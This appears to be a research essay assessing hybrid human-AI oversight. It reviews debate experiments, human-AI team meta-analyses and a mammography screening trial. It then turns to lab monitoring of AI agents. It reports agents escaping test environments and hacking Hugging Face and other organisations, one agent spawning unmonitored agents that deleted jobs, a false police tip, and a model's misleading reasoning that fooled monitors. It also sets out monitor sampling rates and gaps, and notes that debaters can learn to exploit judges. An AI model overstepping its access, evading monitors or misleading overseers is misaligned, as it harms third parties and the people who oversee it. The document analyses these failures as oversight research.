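Experiments in 2025 and 2026 moved away from stories hidden from the judge. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. Each person judged several scientific claims before and after talking to one or two copies of GPT-4o. The AIs had reference sources to cite, so they still had information the judges lacked.

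*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. They relied on what they already knew about ten obscure scientific and technical subjects, rather than on hidden sources. The study had 507 human judges across five conditions, and each judge saw only one subject. In both studies, consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

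| Study | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both studies support the earlier finding that a judge is less likely to be misled when hearing two opposed AIs than when hearing one that may be lying. In 140 of the COVID-19 consultancies, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge ended with the right answer in only 49% of them.

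The 16-point gain in the newer study is probably an overestimate. There were two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and the debate group happened to start well below that. Even if its members were only guessing, their accuracy would tend to rise on a second attempt. Another group read the same kind of debate and then discussed it together. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, before the discussion. That makes a real benefit more likely, although this gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The discussion did not improve accuracy further. Combining judges' separate answers, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

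Even with the help of a debate, people scored far below what other AI models achieved without one. Carro and colleagues gave the same questions to five commercial models that they considered weaker than the debaters, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Before reading any debate, the models scored between 84% and 93%. The questions mostly tested knowledge that the models had and the public lacked, so people had little to contribute. But the same would be true of much of the technical work that labs want to oversee.

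### Winning by rhetoric

Debaters trained to win might also learn tricks that work on people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested such tricks on 369 people who judged debates about four detective stories. One AI accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or put more emphasis on an early piece of information. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The study had too few judges to establish an effect for any one trick.

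Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. The opposing AI couldn't point out the trick, because the researchers left its speeches unchanged when they rewrote the other side's. They therefore showed that people are vulnerable to rhetoric, but didn't test the main argument for debate, which is that an alert opponent would protect them.

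Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weak evidence that order matters, because the truthful side always spoke first in the same two mystery stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder.

### AI judges in place of people

Much recent research on debate uses a weaker AI as the judge. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges. AI judges are even more common when researchers train the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a weak judge that reads an answer and a critic's argument, then supplies the reward for training.

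Researchers can change one thing at a time when they use AI judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) covers debates between many models of different ability, which would be very expensive to repeat with people, but it assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. Researchers can also remove the hidden text and rerun the debates. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate without the hidden text no longer consistently beat a judge who answered directly.

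Researchers have also begun to test whether debaters learn to cheat during training, with mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than training with ordinary AI feedback, but another team found that debaters learned to exploit their judge.

However, an AI judge is a poor guide to how people will respond. Khan and colleagues' AI judges scored 76% with a debate, while their human judges scored 88%. Carro and colleagues' AI judges also differed from each other. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

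Telling a model to act like a particular kind of person doesn't reliably make it judge as that person would. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants, and these judges were 78.5% accurate after debates, against 70.1% for the people they were meant to imitate. Claude Sonnet 4 was implausibly stubborn when Carro and colleagues told it to hold a false belief about a subject, answering only 13% of the questions correctly before the debate and 8% afterwards.

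An AI judge can't show what people would add either, but it may still help researchers find arguments that mislead people. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved no judge in the opposite direction. The debates they kept also influenced people. They didn't show people the rejected versions, so it isn't clear whether the AI judges picked out the more misleading rewrites or whether almost any rewrite would have influenced people.

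## What pooled studies and medicine show about human-AI teams

Most of the oversight experiments used untrained raters on artificial tasks. Researchers in medicine and other fields have tested people working with AI in hundreds of other experiments, some with experts and real patients. A meta-analysis pools such experiments by putting their results on a common scale and averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

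*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis of human-AI teams. It includes 74 of the 5,126 papers found in a search for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. These papers contain 106 experiments and 370 separate results. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and how well they did together.

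For each result, the researchers compared the team with the person or the AI, whichever had the better average alone. A positive difference is complementarity, which they call synergy. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which divides it by the usual spread of scores. If test scores typically spread about ten points either side of the average, a g of 0.5 means a gain of about five points.

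| Results included | Team compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Subtasks divided in advance | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

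On average, the human-AI teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64, though that figure may be too high. The preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) reports signs that journals more readily published studies in which AI helped people. It reports no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

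In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Passing or flagging an agent's record is a decision task, and the AI is now often the better judge, so oversight falls into both of the groups with the worst results. Sampura's later plan, in which people and AI write specifications together, is a creation task. The average effect for creation tasks is better, but it comes from only 34 results and could be zero.

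One research team in the meta-analysis tested different tasks using the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. On identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If so, raters will be worst at using an AI's help on the tasks they are worst at, which are also where they need it most.

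In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence about assistance but includes very little about routing, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Combining independent judgements has produced better results. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* used more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because the two made different errors. Agreement between two judges is good evidence that a diagnosis is right, because judges who are both wrong will often name different illnesses. Agreement is weaker evidence when the only verdicts are "suspicious" and "fine", because two judges who are both wrong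 will always give the same verdict.

The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will do.

### An update and a rebuttal

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents did nearly all the work, from finding papers to copying out the numbers. They screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers with 1,955 results. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

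Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the other 91% can't show complementarity, however much the AI helped people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes tests that would always report scores for people alone, the AI alone, and the team, along with the minutes of human time and the amount of computing each team used. The lab is still preparing its own tests.

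The larger loss in the update doesn't show that teams are getting worse. The two studies pooled different experiments, their margins of error overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the newer loss to 0.20. *Confirmation bias* also notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no clear effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

The update does link dividing the work between people and AI to better results (p = 0.031). However, the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. A model from a rival company checked the work of the researchers' agents. It agreed with 90% of the decisions it checked on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers. The researchers made similar checks themselves, but say these were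 too small to establish how reliable the agents are.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. They reviewed all 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 items, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten papers included groups that received this feedback.

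Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. Teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = −0.31), while teams with both did better (g = 0.30). This is plausible because people who repeatedly see the AI's fluent explanations lead to wrong answers can learn to discount them. But the positive estimate comes from 24 results, and the true effect could be zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, which Berger and colleagues accept is necessary to show whether feedback causes the improvement.

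Their idea fits the early success of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants saw the right answer after every question and went on to outperform their assistant. A lab could train its raters the same way, using questions with known answers. The raters would learn the typical mistakes of one model on one kind of task, and would have to start again when the lab replaced the model.

### Why people misjudge AI advice

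In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested how an AI's explanations affect the people working with it. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive and answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

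Explanations persuade in this way partly because people read them instead of working through the problem. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think more before accepting an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 people to change the ingredients of meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion with an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy hard thinking. A lab that asks raters to decide first also gets an independent human judgement that a router can use.

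Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared an AI's explanations with search results as aids to fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. The 80 crowdworkers were about as accurate with either, and faster with the explanations, but they tended to believe the AI when it was wrong. They relied on the AI less when it argued both sides, though this did no better than search results. Similarly, DeepMind's fact-checking raters did worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw its full argument.

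Experts often make the opposite mistake of relying on AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but they gave its output too little weight, so its help didn't improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar proposed showing clinicians the AI's advice only when they are unsure, a form of threshold routing.

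*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors, too, gained little from a language model. They scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But doctors can also rely on AI too much, despite their expertise. In another study in the same review, a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained to use AI.

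Long-term use of AI assistance may also weaken the skills people need to check AI's work. Sánchez reports a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, doctors found such a growth in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop. If the effect is real, raters who use an AI assistant every day could gradually stop catching mistakes they would once have noticed unaided.

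### Routing in breast cancer screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a form of learning to defer in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. Their system learned when to defer to clinicians from past cases that included the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. On records from British breast screening, it gave 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers while missing no more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' work by 66%. It also reduced false alarms in tuberculosis screening, but with only three of the five commercial AI systems tested. All the tests used old cases, so the system did not affect any patient's care.

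The Swedish MASAI trial tested a simpler rule on real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial combined routing with assistance.

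Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures for detection and workload come from Sánchez's summary of an earlier paper on the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025).

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
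| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Because they include cancers that the readers missed, they are the most important check on the AI group's lighter reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI support was no more than 20% higher, and they did,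 since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The higher sensitivity comes mainly from the extra cancers that screening found in the AI group. Some of these may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer, so it isn't yet clear how much the extra detections helped the women.

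However, the radiologists did 44% less reading, found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. No other trial of human-AI judging described so far has tested a routing rule on this scale and then followed up for two years to find out what the rule missed.

However, MASAI had no group in which AI alone read the mammograms, so it shows that radiologists do better with AI than without it, but not whether they add anything to the AI, which is the question for Sampura. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to let AI replace the radiologist. The accuracy of AI alone varied so much between studies that the review advises each screening programme to test it locally. It adds that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown an increase in detection.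 England launched a much larger trial in November 2026, set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Unlike the routers in the oversight experiments, the MASAI rule also had at least one person read every mammogram, including those with cancers the AI had scored too low. It gave extra human attention to the cases that looked most dangerous, whereas threshold routing gives it to the cases the AI is unsure about. Having a person read every mammogram matters because in a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, about 55% of the interval cancers had scores below 10. A lab with tens of millions of agent records can't have a person read every one.

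### What screening has that AI oversight lacks

Breast screening suits a human-AI team because the people reading the images are trained specialists, the task changes little from year to year, they can usually find out later whether a reading was correct, and nothing in the images is designed to deceive them.

A lab can get the first of these by hiring experts, at least for the small share of cases that a router sends to people. Nobody yet knows how much better experts would do than online raters, but the bird and hotel-review results suggest that skilled people also make better use of an AI's help.

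Stability is harder to arrange. Even in screening, a software update can change how the routing works. In the Norwegian study, a newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version that MASAI used. In AI oversight, the lab may replace both the judge and the model it judges within months, and a rule that worked on one model's mistakes may not suit the next model's.

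The third condition, later confirmation, lets a hospital find out what its readers missed, correct its routing rule and give the readers the feedback that Berger and colleagues think is so important. Some failures of AI agents are also discovered later, as when a customer notices a missing payment. But an agent that deletes the evidence of its mistake may leave nothing to find, and planted faults can only partly make up for that.

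A model in training receives a higher reward for every bad answer that its judge accepts, so it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Tumours don't adapt to radiologists' mistakes in this way, and no lab can buy that advantage. The evidence from medicine is therefore most relevant to monitoring finished models for familiar, accidental failures. It is much weaker support for using a hybrid judge in training, or against a model that is deliberately hiding what it does.

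In one respect, screening is more like monitoring than most of the oversight experiments are. Screening finds cancer in only five or six of every 1,000 women, and missing a case is far worse than calling a healthy woman back. Serious misbehaviour by an agent is presumably also rare and harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average. To find out whether a person prevents such errors, a lab would have to count them separately, as the MASAI trial did by following women after a clear result.

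### Why the results are hard to generalise

Human uplift studies, which compare people who have access to an AI with people who don't, face many of the same difficulties. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies. Many of the studies tested whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

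The AI model may change during an experiment. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study found that, after an update, a model had started refusing requests it used to carry out, and the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens halfway through a three-month study, participants in the first and second halves will have used different tools under the same name. Companies could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers until the study ends.

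It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. Patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug on their own, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If people in the comparison group do so, an uplift study will underestimate how useful AI is, and the supposedly unaided raters in an oversight study will be less independent of the AI, as may have happened in the May study by Xu and colleagues. Researchers can lend people locked-down laptops or let them admit to cheating without a penalty, but both are easier in a laboratory than with raters working from home.

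Study participants often stand in for the people researchers want to learn about. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals with different motives, and one study of legal work used law students because lawyers cost too much. Oversight research uses substitutes for both people and models, with raters in place of experts and models told to deceive in place of models that have learned to deceive on their own.

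People's skill with AI also changes. One of the researchers expected a complete novice to gain little from a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed at the task after six months of practice. A study of today's raters could therefore underestimate how well experienced raters will do. It could also overestimate how well they will do with a later model whose mistakes are harder to see, and no single experiment can show which effect will be larger.

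Paskov and colleagues advise governments to rely on several studies with different designs instead of any single trial. Running several studies of hybrid judges will be expensive. A lab can run an AI-only judge on a new model's records overnight, but it has to recruit and pay people again to learn whether they still add anything.

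## How human oversight has worked in deployed systems

Frontier labs already use people and AI together to monitor their own agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which an AI monitor flags records as suspicious and human reviewers judge them. This is a simple form of routing. The kind of hybrid judge Sampura wants to build would also send people the records that the AI could not classify confidently.

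### What reaches a person

The figures in the table show how much of Anthropic's internal AI traffic its monitors read. They come from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report. A tool call is a step in which a model acts, such as running a program or opening a web page.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
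| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms, and about 50 records a week reach Anthropic's researchers. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents sent staff about 1,000 records in five months, nearly the same rate. If each record took half an hour, each lab's reviewers would have about 25 hours of work a week, less than one full-time job. The labs could therefore have people review many more records.

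The low sampling rates are a more basic problem, because even a better judge can't assess exchanges it never receives. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor has a 1-in-500 chance of reading any one exchange. If a harmful run contained 100 exchanges, each sampled independently, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one.

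Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents, but it takes place after the agents have acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that monitors high-risk tests in real time. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically. Both labs are thus automating the urgent decision and leaving people to work out what happened and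 whether the work can safely resume.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI adopted the 30-minute rule after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The company used AI monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the models in these tests. But people did notice warning signs, and OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

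In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the right test and identified the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its significance.

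The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked it whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Another security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the next day that the attackers were probably their own models.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The distinction matters for Sampura's bet because the responders on 27 June understood much of what the agents were doing, so a more accurate judge would have told them little. They needed a rule to stop the test by default, or someone with the authority and willingness to stop it.

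OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but its researchers had used what they learned from the attack to make their monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and a monitor tuned on one incident will usually recognise that incident. It would be more useful to know how many false alarms the monitor raises on ordinary tests and whether it would catch a different kind of attack.

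The outside investigation didn't cover most of the human decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack but not the sightings in May, the advice on 27 June or the alert on 19 July. Outsiders therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of how its staff responded.

### What exposed Anthropic's incidents

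On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and two days later Anthropic started searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

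The AI agents doing the search missed a fourth break-in, from January, because the search left out a set of records. Anthropic's staff came across those records in August while gathering material for METR, so the prospect of an outside review helped before the review began.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per record, people would have needed about 153,000 hours to do the same review, which would have been impractical.

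It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had an earlier warning, as people at OpenAI did. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked for a second time whether anyone at either organisation had seen unusual activity before 23 July. The office also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

In another incident, which involved no hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A monitor looking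 for break-ins could easily have missed a completed web form. Anyone who read the record would probably have seen the problem at once, but an AI asked to look for false statements to real people might have seen it too.

In the first of two smaller cases, an Anthropic employee's agent started other agents that ran outside the monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. In the second case, human review worked, but slowly. Claude agents refused parts of a task, and the people running them didn't notice until a manual review three days later, according to a news item on the trading site Webull.

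Reviewers can also stop receiving alerts without knowing it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who supply human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting responsible also switched off logging, so no flags reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the records it still held. Excluding deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 records, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. For eleven months, reviewers had seen no flags, just as they would have if the filters were working and the contractors were behaving well. A lab could tell these situations apart by regularly planting a few bad records and checking that they reach reviewers.

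### An explanation that persuaded people and AI

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In its written reasoning, the model kept returning to that idea even as evidence mounted that its surroundings were real.

Anthropic at first largely accepted this explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had decided that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. Its researchers had rerun the model from different points in the record, changing the evidence each time. Making it clearer that the targets were real hardly changed the model's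 behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on the incidents, and the new live monitors caught them reliably. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk. The same explanation had misled people at Anthropic, though their mistake was less serious because they had already recognised the incident as harmful and were wrong only about its cause. Even so, passing cases between people and an AI monitor does not help if both accept an agent's misleading explanation.

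The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A lab could therefore ask reviewers, human or AI, to judge what an agent did before they read its reasons. Reviewers would still need to see the reasons afterwards, because the models in the Hugging Face attack often wrote openly that they were exceeding their instructions.

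A model's reasoning may also become less useful to human reviewers and AI monitors at the same time. Korbak and colleagues mention that Tomek Korbak had worked on finding out why OpenAI's Astra-class models were harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. Since people and AI monitors would be relying on the same text, neither could make up for the other.

### How much people can review

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than people could vet them. Automated AI checks flagged tasks that were broken or open to cheating, and a person had to rule on each flag. In some cases, reviewers wrongly dismissed a flag as a false alarm, and the flawed task stayed in training longer than it should have.

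Here people overruled an AI that was right, which is the opposite of the correction Sampura hopes for. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the same reviewers correctly dismissed, so these errors alone don't show that Anthropic would do better without the reviewers. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various problems and put those back only after fixing them.

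Reviewers of ordinary software can face similar pressure when developers use AI to write more code. Suppose a company's developers go from making 1,000 changes to making 2,000, and the share that someone later reverts, or undoes, stays at 2%. That would be evidence against an obvious collapse in quality, but the number of reverted changes would still double, from 20 to 40. The figure also leaves out faults that nobody notices and faults that developers patch without reverting the change. If reviewers had stopped reading carefully and approved a change that slowly leaked customer data, the fault might not appear in the figures for months. A steady share of reverts can't establish whether people reviewed the extra code as carefully as before, or whether they needed to.

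People who use coding agents also act as reviewers when an agent asks permission to take a risky step. It is hard to tell from the share of requests they approve how carefully they review them. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user approves 97 and a careless one approves all 100. Both rates are high, so the only way to tell the two users apart is to check how they responded to the three harmful requests.

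OpenAI now offers a mode in which a second model reviews riskier requests and either blocks them or asks the user. In early tests, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face records it examined. If it works as well in ordinary use, people will see fewer requests, and a larger share of them will deserve attention.

The Bloomberg story about Sampura mentions studies suggesting that AI can outperform people at spotting vulnerabilities in models, but doesn't name them. The strongest such comparison described so far is OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment, in which AI caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did. But a bug in a short program may be quite different from a weakness in a model or its safeguards. A skilled person can still find such weaknesses. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in February and March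 found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. No AI attempted the same exercise for comparison.

### What a lab would need from a hybrid judge

A hybrid judge that waits for a person is too slow to block an agent's next action. It could be used for the slower decisions that the labs already leave to people, such as ruling on flagged training tasks, grading tests before release and deciding whether a paused experiment can restart. Sampura's plan to begin with outside evaluators suits this kind of work.

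The cost of monitoring depends mostly on how many records people review. If an AI monitor costs one cent a record and a qualified reviewer costs $20 a record (15 minutes at $80 an hour), monitoring a million records with AI alone costs $10,000. Sending one in a thousand to a person adds $20,000, which triples the total. A lab might pay that to catch an agent attacking another company, but probably not to correct a few harmless errors.

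Access to agents' records may be harder to arrange than money. The records can contain a company's code, its customers' data and the private reasoning of unreleased models, so a lab can't simply post them on Prolific. Anthropic has particular reason for caution because, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for it exploited a flaw to reach an unreleased model and had access to it for about two weeks.

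METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and private information about how they monitored those models. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Anthropic's later agreement with METR lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets employees share confidential information.

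Sampura could avoid some of these problems by giving its software to a lab and letting the lab's staff act as the human judges. It would then have to show that the method works with them, because its experiments so far have used online raters.

When Anthropic adapted its live classifier for training, it changed the design to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier. A hybrid judge used in training would need the same protection, since a model can learn from a person's verdicts as well as an AI's.

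Most importantly, the lab would need proof that the hybrid does better than its current AI monitor. The incidents can't provide this, partly because the public hears about oversight mainly when it fails. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have handled dozens of other alerts correctly. The incidents also can't show what would have happened with a different judge. OpenAI can replay its records through a new monitor, but it can't find out what its staff would have done with the extra warning.

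A lab could get better evidence by having the AI and a person judge the same records separately, then asking experts to settle the disagreements without knowing which side gave which verdict. The records should include some that the monitor passed, because flagged records don't show what it missed. Serious misbehaviour is probably too rare for a random sample to contain much of it. If one record in 100,000 were seriously harmful, people would have to read 100,000 to expect to find one. The lab would therefore also need to include planted faults and past incidents that nobody had used to tune either judge.

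The test would need more human work than the labs do now. At 50 records a week, collecting 1,000 human verdicts would take 20 weeks, and by then the lab might have replaced the monitor. Ten reviewers each judging 20 records a day would finish in one working week.
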